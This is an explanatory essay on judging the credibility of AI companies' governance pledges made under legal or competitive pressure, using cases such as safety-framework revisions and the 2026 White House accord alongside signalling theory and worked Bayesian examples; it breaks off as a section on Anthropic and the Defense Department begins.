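# How much to trust governance pledges made under legal or competitive pressure

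## Pledges, pressure and the two reasons a pledge may be kept

A governance pledge is a company's public or contractual promise about how it will run itself or limit its own conduct, such as a promise to put a safety committee on the board, to test a product before selling it, or to stay out of a line of business. Such pledges matter more than usual in artificial intelligence (AI), because most of what AI companies do to manage risk is still voluntary. A few jurisdictions have started to write parts of it into law, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which is also the source for the point about voluntary practice.

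Companies often make governance pledges under pressure. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with US President Donald Trump ("frontier" refers to the most capable AI models). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, traces the meeting to a run of AI cybersecurity incidents and to developers' own calls for a slower pace, at a time when Congress could not agree on a law. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. To judge whether the six companies will keep it, an outsider can ask what sort of company would sign it and what would happen to a company that signed and then did nothing. The answers may support opposite predictions.

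### Legal and competitive pressure

Legal pressure on a company comes from regulators investigating it, plaintiffs suing it, authorities whose approval it needs, and legislatures threatening new statutes. In August 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator took the social media company X to the High Court over its use of European users' public posts to train its AI system, Grok. X responded with an undertaking, which is a promise to an authority or court in return for its approval, its non-objection or the end of a case. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that the proceedings ended on 4 September, when X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently. X gave this permanent promise to the court, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

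Competitive pressure comes from rivals, and from customers, investors and staff who can take their business, money or labour elsewhere. Early in 2026 OpenAI took over a Pentagon deal that its rival Anthropic had held. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then added clauses to the contract, including one against intentionally using its system to surveil US citizens.

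Legal and competitive pressure often occur together, but they tend to produce different kinds of commitment. The Irish regulator could obtain X's promise in court. OpenAI's employees and customers got clauses in a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon, to which they are not parties. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report back, according to Fortune (2026), and legal experts questioned how enforceable the new restrictions were. Competition can also discourage a company from keeping a pledge it has made, since being careful costs money that a rival may be spending on a better product.

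### The forms a pledge can take

The same promise can come in a form that a company can drop in an afternoon or in one that would take years to undo. From weakest to strongest, the usual forms are:

1. A public statement: an executive tells an audience what the company intends, and can later tell it something else.
2. A self-published policy: the company writes down rules for itself and keeps the power to rewrite them.
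3. A signed declaration: the company's leaders put their names to a text alongside other companies or governments.
4. An agreement with an authority: the company promises an official body something specific in return for a decision it wants, as OpenAI did with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025.
5. A court order: a judge orders the company to do what it promised, often through a consent decree (a settlement that the court adopts as its own order), and can punish a breach.
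6. A change to the corporate charter: the company rewrites the document that sets out its purpose and who controls it, so that going back usually takes a formal vote.

Most AI pledges take the weaker forms in the upper half of that list. The typical self-published policy is the safety framework, in which an AI company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and find that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow them. Pledges can change form. Companies began publishing these frameworks on their own in 2023, and sixteen developers signed a commitment in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. California has since passed a law that sets transparency requirements for them.

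A signature adds less to a pledge than one might expect. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US government's committee on foreign investment, and by law those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The September 2026 White House accord does badly against that standard in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, where Martin found nothing in the accord that legally compels any signatory to change its behaviour. Within six weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral had signed a second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports much the same complaint about it from the French group CeSIA, that it lacks teeth.

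The order of the list is rough, and the charter's place in it is the most doubtful. A charter, unlike a press release, can bind managers who joined after the company made the promise. But charters tend to state purposes in broad terms. Anthropic's commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and a judge would find it hard to decide when the company had stopped doing that. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, whose parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations (companies whose charters name a social purpose alongside profit). Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when the mission and the money conflict. If that is right, a narrow, monitored court order may well bind a company more tightly than a broad purpose in its charter.

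### Willingness and cost

Suppose a company makes a pledge and keeps it for five years. The company may have been willing, meaning that it would have done the same thing without being made to. In that case the pledge caused little or nothing, but it gave outsiders evidence of something about the company that was otherwise hard to see. Or the company may have been unwilling and kept the pledge only because breaking it would have been worse for the company. In that case the pledge was not evidence of anything good about the company, but it still worked because it changed the company's incentives.

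While a company is keeping a pledge, outsiders cannot tell whether it does so willingly or only to avoid a penalty. A willing company keeps its pledge after the regulator loses interest, at least until its managers change their minds or are replaced, whereas an unwilling one stops once the penalty is gone.

The commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 come close to testing whether companies will keep a pledge willingly, because the commitments carried no penalties and nobody set up a way to monitor them. Companies signed when they faced the prospect of regulation, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records their intention to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments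 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, lowest at 13%.

The wording was nearly the same for every company and there was no penalty beyond embarrassment, so most of that spread must come from differences in what the companies wanted to do, were already doing, and chose to publish. Publication matters a good deal, because a company that did the work without disclosing it scored zero. This may partly explain the average of 17% for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), since companies have security reasons to say little about it. The scores are therefore a noisy measure of willingness, and they can't be used to establish whether the pledge made any difference. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories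 of future commitments report within months on what they did, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they would have without signing.

Pressure tends to weaken a pledge as evidence of willingness, but it can also increase the consequences of breaking it. A company in trouble has a reason to make promises regardless of its intentions. At the August 2024 hearing, for example, the judge remarked that X seemed to have accepted that certain protective measures were necessary, yet had put them in place only months after it began processing the data. A promise made after the lawsuit does little to show that X would have behaved this way on its own. But the regulator's pressure also put the promise before a court, where breaking it is a serious matter, so someone who thinks poorly of X's intentions can still expect it to keep this particular promise.

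Google had neither reason to keep its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the company's work on analysing drone footage for the US military, and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Under that pressure, even managers who saw nothing wrong with the work had good reason to publish some principles. The pressure also created no penalty for breaking the pledge that would remain once the pressure eased. Chief executive Sundar Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for following the principles (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*). In February 2025, Google removed the vows on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*).

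Pressure makes a pledge more believable only if someone uses it to create a penalty for breaking the pledge that will last after the pressure ends. Martin's main objection to the 2026 accord is that it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. The leaders who signed may sincerely believe that their companies should slow down to work on safety, Martin writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, but whether they will depends on whether safety violations can be made to cost more than racing ahead does.

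### A tenant at an eviction hearing

Suppose a landlord has taken a tenant to court over loud parties, and at the hearing the tenant promises to be quiet from now on. How much should the judge believe the promise?

The judge starts with a prior probability that the tenant is willing to live quietly, estimated before considering the promise. If experience suggests that half of such tenants are willing, the prior is 50%. The promise is a signal, an act from which an observer infers something hidden, here the tenant's willingness. How informative it is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the promise is from a willing tenant than from an unwilling one.

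In an invented example, a judge sees 100 tenants who are willing to be quiet and 100 who are not, all facing eviction. Of the willing tenants, 99 promise to be quiet. So do 90 of the unwilling ones, because they also want to keep their homes. The likelihood ratio is 99 to 90, or 1.1. Of the 189 tenants who promise, 99 are willing, so a promise raises the probability that a tenant is willing only from 50% to 52%. Such a promise is close to cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and carries no penalty if it proves false.

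The same promise would be stronger evidence of willingness if the tenant had gone to the neighbours and made it before anyone complained. Perhaps 30 in 100 willing tenants would do that, and only 5 in 100 unwilling ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 6, and the chance that a tenant who made the promise is willing would rise to 30 in 35, or 86%.

The judge at the hearing could require every tenant who promises quiet to accept an order under which one more proven complaint ends the tenancy. The order is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes a person for acting differently later or makes it impossible. The judge would still think each tenant only 52% likely to be willing to keep quiet. Without the order, only the 99 willing tenants would keep their promises. With it, if 72 of the 90 unwilling tenants decide that the parties are not worth losing a home over, 171 of the 189 promises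 hold, about 90%.

An arrangement can both show willingness and penalize backing out. If tenants could decline the order, some unwilling ones would, so accepting it would give the judge some evidence that a tenant was willing to comply, as well as exposing the tenant to a penalty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls statements or actions "costly signals" if the sender will lose something by backing down, and counts some public commitments to test AI models among them.

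A penalty deters only if somebody is likely to notice the breach, and here the comparison with companies fails. Neighbours can hear a party through the wall, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell whether it skipped a test it had promised to run.

### The questions to answer, in order

Someone with a company's pledge in hand has to work through five questions:

1. What does the text commit the company to, and does it contain escape clauses, meaning wording that lets the company change, suspend or reinterpret the pledge without breaking it?
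2. What does the timing reveal? Would an unwilling company have made the same promise at that moment?
3. What would breaking the pledge cost, who could make the company pay, and how would they find out?
4. How have similar pledges fared? The share of comparable past pledges that companies kept is the base rate.
5. Taking all of this together, how probable is it that the company will keep this pledge, and for how long?

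## Establishing what the text commits the company to

Reading the text comes first because the other four questions depend on it. Until readers know what would count as breaking a pledge, they can't judge what the company would lose by breaking it or how often companies keep similar pledges. Summaries are a poor guide because they tend to give a pledge's purpose, while any obligation depends on the verbs, definitions and exceptions in the full text.

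### Seven questions for any clause

The easiest way to work through a long document is to take one promise at a time and ask the same seven questions about each. Most of the examples below come from safety frameworks, twelve of which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

1. Who makes the promise? A sentence that begins "we will" commits the company. One that begins "AI developers should" commits nobody in particular.
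2. What act does the company promise? Anthropic committed at one point to develop plans for auditing its security programme, a promise it could keep by writing the plans.
3. What triggers the act? Most companies promise safeguards once a model gives an attacker something like "meaningful uplift", and don't define how much help is meaningful.
4. By when must the company act? Naver, a South Korean internet company, once set itself a test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve frameworks have next to nothing on how often the company will test.
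5. How would a breach show? xAI had committed to share evaluation results, and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests). Anyone could see that the card was missing, unlike a skipped internal test.
6. Who may amend or waive the promise? OpenAI's leadership is "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", so the people who make the promise can also excuse the company from it.
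7. How long does it last? The 2023 White House commitments ran until regulation replaced them. A policy with no stated term lasts until the company publishes the next version.

Where the text has no answer, the company will supply one later, and an unwilling company will supply the one that suits it.

### From "must" to "may"

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, ranks the verbs of commitment on four rungs, from firmest to weakest:

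- "must", "will", "commit to", and the plain present tense ("we test every model")
- "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
- "may", "could", "consider"
- "recommend", "encourage"

On the top rung, failing to act is a breach. On the second, a critic would have to show that the company never really tried, which is close to impossible from outside. A company can't break a "may", because the word permits both acting and not acting. Zhu places the present tense on the top rung because policy documents use it for standing rules, but this placement is debatable. A company could reply that "we test every model" was a description, and was true when published. That reply would be harder to make about "we will test every model".

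A pledge can use a firm verb like "will" and still commit the company to very little, as in "will consider", or weaken the verb with "as appropriate" a few words later. In lists, Zhu treats every item after "including" as part of the promise, and items after "for example" or "such as" as illustrations that a company can drop without changing the promise.

xAI's framework shows how much a change of verb can do. The company published a draft in February 2025 and a revised version in August, and Stelling and colleagues set the two side by side. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give such teams, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. The draft had a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately"; the August text has "we may notify".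 Red teams and law enforcement appear in both documents, so someone skimming for topics would notice little difference. xAI published no account of what it had changed.

### Escape clauses and how much the frameworks commit to

The plainest escape clause lets the company change its pledge, as in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025): "We may change our approach over time as we gain experience".

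Other escape clauses are easier to miss. In the same document, Google DeepMind says it will accept the security around a dangerous model if the protection reaches a recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The company can therefore satisfy the clause with its own opinion. Meta promised to bring certain risks down to "moderate" levels but didn't define "moderate". OpenAI says in a footnote that variants derived from a model below its "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Some companies also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival goes without them.

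There is a reasonable case for flexible wording, because methods for measuring AI risk are young and a rigid rule may turn out to be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using a framework to help a company's own staff develop their practices and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account. Flexible wording suits internal use but makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues judge that current frameworks are better suited to internal use.

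Their scores give some idea of how much the texts contain. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies did best at setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve earned at least half marks. None earned more than half marks for a promise to halt development if its safeguards fell short. All twelve scored zero on a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

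The median score of 18% is less damning than it sounds, because the standard was deliberately demanding and parts of it call for methods that may not exist yet. The more telling figure is 54%, which a company could have scored by copying the best provision that any of the twelve had already published on each criterion. It is therefore hard to argue that firmer wording is impossible, although a company far from the technical frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make. The scoring also took judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

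These scores measure only wording. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other evidence of safety practice, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Weak wording also makes a pledge easier to keep, so a company's record of keeping weak pledges is little evidence that it would keep a firm one.

### One clause in two versions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its framework around "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could let a model cause severe harm without safeguards. One of them covers models good enough at AI research that they could make AI advance much faster. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for such models when it announced version 2.0 of the framework.

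Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set the threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 ...". Seven months later, version 3.0 set it at a model that "has been used" in this way, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The table applies the seven questions to both versions. A "safety case" is an argument, supported by evidence, that the company has reduced a risk far enough.

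| Question | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise? | Google, for reviewing its own models. The security level is a recommendation to the whole field. | The same |
| What act? | A governance body must find the safety case adequate | The same |
| What triggers it? | A model that can cause, or has caused, a substantial speed-up, with doubling as the example and 2020–2024 as the baseline | A model that has caused a substantial speed-up over "historical rates" |
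| By when? | Before general release | Before any external release or large internal deployment |
| How would a breach show? | Outsiders could compare the pace of progress with a doubling. Google "aims" to inform governments of a serious unmitigated risk. | Outsiders have no number to compare with. The aim to inform governments remains. |
| Who may amend or waive it? | Google. It names three councils as examples of who approves its response. | Google. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides. |
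| How long does it last? | Until the next version, which came after seven and a half months | Until the next version, which came after almost seven months |

Removing the "2x" made the clause somewhat harder to test. The number was only an example, so Google had never promised to act at exactly double speed, but the example gave readers a rough idea of what "substantially" meant, and a critic could have cited it. Replacing the 2020 to 2024 baseline with "historical rates" also makes the clause harder to test, because the new baseline could come to include the fast years that the threshold is meant to detect.

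The removal of the word "can" may matter more. Under version 2.0, a model able to double the pace of progress crossed the threshold even if nobody had yet used it that way. Under version 3.0, the acceleration must already have happened. Google also removed a sentence stating that its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". That sentence did not commit Google to a pause, but version 3.0 has no equivalent for further development. Google also changed its statement that it "will" update a safety case after release to one that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary".

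One change, however, expanded the commitment. Version 2.0 required a review only before general release, so Google could have used a model to speed up its own research without one. Version 3.0 also requires a review before large internal deployments, where a speed-up in research would probably begin. On balance, Google promises reviews in more situations than before, but outsiders are less able to tell when one is required.

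Readers could not have learned most of this from Google's announcement. According to Zhu, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The trade press focused on the additions, and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) listed a new threshold for harmful manipulation first among the updates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) leaves the research-speed clause unchanged but replaces a promise to update the framework at least once a year with a promise to review it. None of the six items in Google's list of changes mentions this.

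### Changes that companies do not announce

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how common such omissions are. For each of the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, Zhu collected the framework's public versions and anything the company had published about its revisions, such as a changelog or blog post. Only seven developers had more than one version. From those seven, Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, recording whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or appeared for the first time.

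Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For every material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn by reading only the company's own account. Under the strict test, a change is silent unless that reader would learn that this particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Under the lenient test, a change is silent only if the account doesn't even point to the group of commitments where it occurred.

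Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but its 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns from this that the schedule changed, but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent. The change counts as silent under the strict test but not under the lenient one.

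xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates rest on the other eight pairs. Those contain 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent under the strict test and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The strict rate ran from 48% for Google DeepMind's version 3.1 to 86% for Microsoft.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework was more than 14,000 words long and explained at length why the company was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict test. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had ended a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, works better than a long explanation, though it does not indicate which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for several smaller revisions, and the one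 that Zhu traced in full showed all five material changes.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) loosened them by weakening them, removing them or moving them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. If the total includes these as gains, the share of changes that loosened commitments falls to 48%.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs. In Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1, all six weakenings were silent, but only two of the ten strengthenings were. Under the lenient test, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. So companies pointed readers to the right area about equally often for both kinds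 of change, but were less likely to make the direction clear when the change was a weakening. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write changelogs may simply be more enthusiastic about new material.

The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the sample, did the first round of coding. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and other Claude models did the reliability checks, so no second person coded anything independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate dropped from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more trustworthy. Nobody has made the same measurement in another industry, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

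### Keeping a record of the promise

An outsider who relies on the company's own account of a revision will probably miss many of the changes, so the first thing to do with a new pledge is to save a dated copy, not just a link. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but omitted the words extending it to models that merely match the frontier. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a companion document on legal compliance, so readers can see its list of changes but cannot check the list against those versions. A copy in the Internet Archive also has a date that neither side controls.

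When a new version appears, a reader can compare it with the saved copy word by word, using any word processor's comparison tool, before reading the announcement. This is the time to apply the seven questions to each changed clause and note any verb that was replaced by a weaker one. Companies do move commitments between documents, so it helps to look for a missing promise in the company's other documents before concluding that it is gone. The reader can then read the announcement and mark what it leaves out. California and the European Union now require some disclosure when a company revises its framework, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment.

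A company should be judged against the version of its framework in force when it acted. The 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattack skills. In August, xAI published the revised framework without those thresholds. Anyone who checked the July release against the August text would miss that Grok 4 had exceeded the earlier thresholds.

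## What the timing of a pledge reveals

Once a reader knows what a pledge commits a company to, the next thing to check is when the company made it. A company under no pressure and a company about to appear in court can publish the same clause, but the promise made just before a hearing is weaker evidence of willingness. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when an observer can learn something from what others do or say, and how outside pressure interferes.

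### Why a signal has to cost the unwilling more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who, before hiring, can see how much education applicants have but not how able they are. In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but a given amount takes the less able twice as much time, money and effort in total.

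Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units raises an applicant's pay by 1, but it costs a less able applicant 1.5 and an able one only 0.75. So only the able study, and the employer's belief about educated applicants is correct. Economists call this outcome separating, because the two groups act differently and an observer can tell them apart. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would produce it. Below 1, the less able would study too, and above 2, even the able would not.

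The alternative is pooling, in which both groups do the same thing. If half the applicants are less able, the employer might pay the average of 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Both groups then gain 0.5 in pay from an education that costs them 0.4 or less, so everybody gets it and the employer learns nothing about who is more able. Spence notes that such a job requirement can persist indefinitely.

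Keeping a pledge costs a willing company less than an unwilling one. Suppose the costs are 2 and 10 in some unit of money, and that making the pledge earns either company goodwill worth 5. Only the willing company will make it. Now suppose a regulator threatens both companies with a case that would cost each of them 20, and offers to drop it in return for the same pledge. Both companies accept, because the reward now exceeds the cost of keeping the pledge, even for the unwilling company.

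This assumes that the unwilling company expects to keep its word. If it can break the pledge later without penalty, it loses nothing by making it, so the pledge is weak evidence of willingness even when the company is under little pressure. The losses from a pledge may also come when the company makes it or only if the company backs out, and this timing affects how well the pledge holds.

Spence adds that a difference in cost may not be enough. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish able workers from the rest, and three would cost them more than they gained. Companies can face the same problem. If the only choices are a vague statement of principles and a moratorium that would ruin the business, a willing company has no good way to distinguish itself, and outsiders shouldn't conclude much from its signing the statement.

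### When costless talk can still inform

Many pledges are cheap talk, but Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk can sometimes be informative. They imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and miserable in the demanding one with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can check how well she does it, she wants it whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim that her ability is high.

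A statement is informative when the speaker wants others to believe it only if it is true. Farrell and Rabin call such statements "self-signaling".

In a middle case, the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker can then communicate only roughly, by revealing which range the truth lies in. An invented example shows why. A company knows what score its safety preparations deserve, from 0 to 100, while outsiders think every score equally likely. The company wants them to believe a score 10 points above the truth, but no higher, because an even better reputation would bring contracts and inspections that it would fail.

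Outsiders can't rely on an exact figure, because the company would add 10 points, outsiders would subtract 10, and the company would then add more. But suppose the company can say only "below 30" or "above 30". Outsiders will guess the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A company whose true score is 20 wants outsiders to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it answers honestly. So does a company at 50. A company at exactly 30 wants outsiders to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so the dividing line has to be at 30. If the company wanted to seem 25 or more points better than it is, no dividing line would work, and outsiders could learn nothing from its answer.

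Pressure makes a company want to exaggerate more, so a general statement about safety may carry some information in a quiet year and none during an investigation. Precise wording helps a great deal when somebody can check the claim, but an exact number that nobody can check is no more believable than a rough one.

For statements about what the speaker will do, such as pledges, Farrell and Rabin add a second test: whether others' belief in the statement gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. They call a statement that passes "self-committing". A company that announces which format it will use for sharing incident reports may pass both tests, if the format is useful only when others adopt it too. A promise to reform, made so that a regulator will close a case, usually fails both. The company wants the regulator to believe the promise whether or not it plans to keep it, and once the case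 is closed, the regulator's belief gives the company no reason to follow through.

Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should, which is a reason to treat an easily made promise under pressure as slightly better than no evidence.

### What pressure does to a good act

Pressure also makes it harder to infer motives from acts that require sacrifice. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who do good deeds partly because they care about the cause, partly to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, and partly to look good. Observers see the deed but have to guess the mix of motives. A larger reward or penalty could explain more of the deed, so observers can attribute less of it to concern for the cause.

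In the simplest version, how much people care about the cause is unrelated to how much they care about money. When observers see an unusually generous act, the weight they should give it as evidence of concern for the cause is then

weight = 1 / (1 + *y*²*s*²)

where *y* is the size of the incentive, and *s* is how much people differ in their concern for money compared with how much they differ in their concern for the cause. With no incentive the weight is 1. If *s* is 1, an incentive of 1 cuts the weight to a half, and an incentive of 3 cuts it to a tenth. Because *y* is squared, a penalty for not acting does the same damage as a reward of equal size for acting.

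If everyone minded a fine equally, the *s* in the formula would be zero, and observers could allow for the fine and learn as much as they would without it. But outsiders rarely know how much a particular company fears an investigation. If they can estimate what a case would cost the company, they can recover some of the lost information, at least for acts that come in degrees, such as how much the company spends on testing. They can recover little from a yes-or-no pledge that nearly every company makes.

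Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, only 30% did. When the women could give the money to a charity, 53% did. The men's responses changed much less. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that payment obscured why a woman was giving blood, and that donating the money made her motive clear again. The results fit the theory, although they show how donors behaved, not what observers thought of them. A company can do something similar by giving up the benefit it could get from a pledge, for instance by making the pledge without asking the regulator to drop the case.

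### Working through the numbers

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate. This example uses invented figures and starts with a 40% chance that the company is willing. Of 1,000 such companies, 400 would be willing and 600 would not.

In a quiet period, with nobody pressing for a pledge:

1. 60% of the willing companies pledge, which is 240.
2. 10% of the unwilling companies pledge, which is 60.
3. Of the 300 companies that pledge, 240 are willing. The chance that one of them is willing is 240/300, or 80%.

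A shortcut is to multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, so the new odds are 12 to 3, which is again a probability of 80%.

Under heavy pressure:

1. 95% of the willing companies pledge, which is 380.
2. 85% of the unwilling companies pledge, which is 510.
3. Of the 890 companies that pledge, 380 are willing. The chance is 380/890, or 43%.

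The ratio has fallen to about 1.1, and the pledge has moved the estimate by only three points. A refusal under the same pressure is more informative. Of the 110 companies in 1,000 that refuse, 20 are willing and 90 are unwilling, so the chance that a refuser is willing is 20/110, or 18%. But because so few companies refuse, an outsider will seldom have a refusal to learn from.

The result depends most on the assumption that 85% of unwilling companies give in to pressure. If the pressure were weaker and only 40% gave in, 240 unwilling companies would pledge alongside the 380 willing ones, and the chance that a pledging company was willing would be 61%. So it is worth finding out how strong the pressure was by checking whether a court date was near, whether the company would have lost a licence or a merger by refusing, and whether other companies in the same position refused.

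All these figures are chances that the company is willing, not that it will keep the pledge.

### Pledges under partial pressure

Most pledges are made under conditions somewhere between a quiet year and a deadline. The table gives invented but plausible numbers for the common situations, each starting from 40%. The order of the rows matters more than the exact values.

| When the company acts | Willing companies that do it | Unwilling companies that do it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is willing |
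|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges before anyone could foresee pressure | 60% | 10% | 6 | 80% |
| Pledges to forestall a law | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 52% |
| Pledges after a complaint | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 46% |
| Pledges under a direct threat | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 43% |
| Pledges far more than the threat required | 30% | 8% | 3.8 | 71% |
| Keeps an earlier pledge under pressure to drop it | 40% | 4% | 10 | 87% |

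An early date is valuable partly because the company can't change it afterwards. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose, from "indices", which they can't alter, and counts a person's past record as an index. But it is hard to tell what a company could foresee. Large companies pay people to watch legislatures, so a pledge that looks spontaneous to the public may follow a lobbyist's warning. A careful reader will check for bills, hearings and inquiries in the year before the pledge, and for trouble at a rival, since companies often expect to be next.

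The threat of a law puts real pressure on companies to make pledges, but the pressure is spread across the whole industry. An unwilling company can let its rivals pledge and still benefit if the law never comes, so a signature is some evidence that a company is willing to do what it promises. It stops being evidence if the government makes clear that it wants every large company to sign, because each company then has to sign to avoid blame for the law. The companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 later scored very differently on carrying them out, so their signatures had done little to distinguish them.

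A complaint puts pressure on a company, but the company may also learn from it about a fault it had missed. If the company is willing to fix the fault, its pledge will look just like one that an unwilling company makes to quiet the complainant. What the company knew before the complaint is better evidence of its willingness than the pledge is. For example, it would be hard to argue that, before the Irish regulator went to court, nobody at X knew about its use of European users' posts.

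When a company makes a pledge under direct threat, any part that goes beyond the demand can still suggest that the company is willing, because an unwilling company would concede as little as possible. But the extra part has to be something an unwilling company would mind doing. Companies can pad a settlement with things they already do, or offer more on one point so that the regulator will drop a demand they dislike more. And if a tougher demand was obviously coming, a company that met it early was still responding to pressure.

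### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Sometimes outside pressure pushes a company to give up a pledge, as when the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressured Anthropic early in 2026. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department had always prohibited two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, where weapons choose and attack targets with no human involved.

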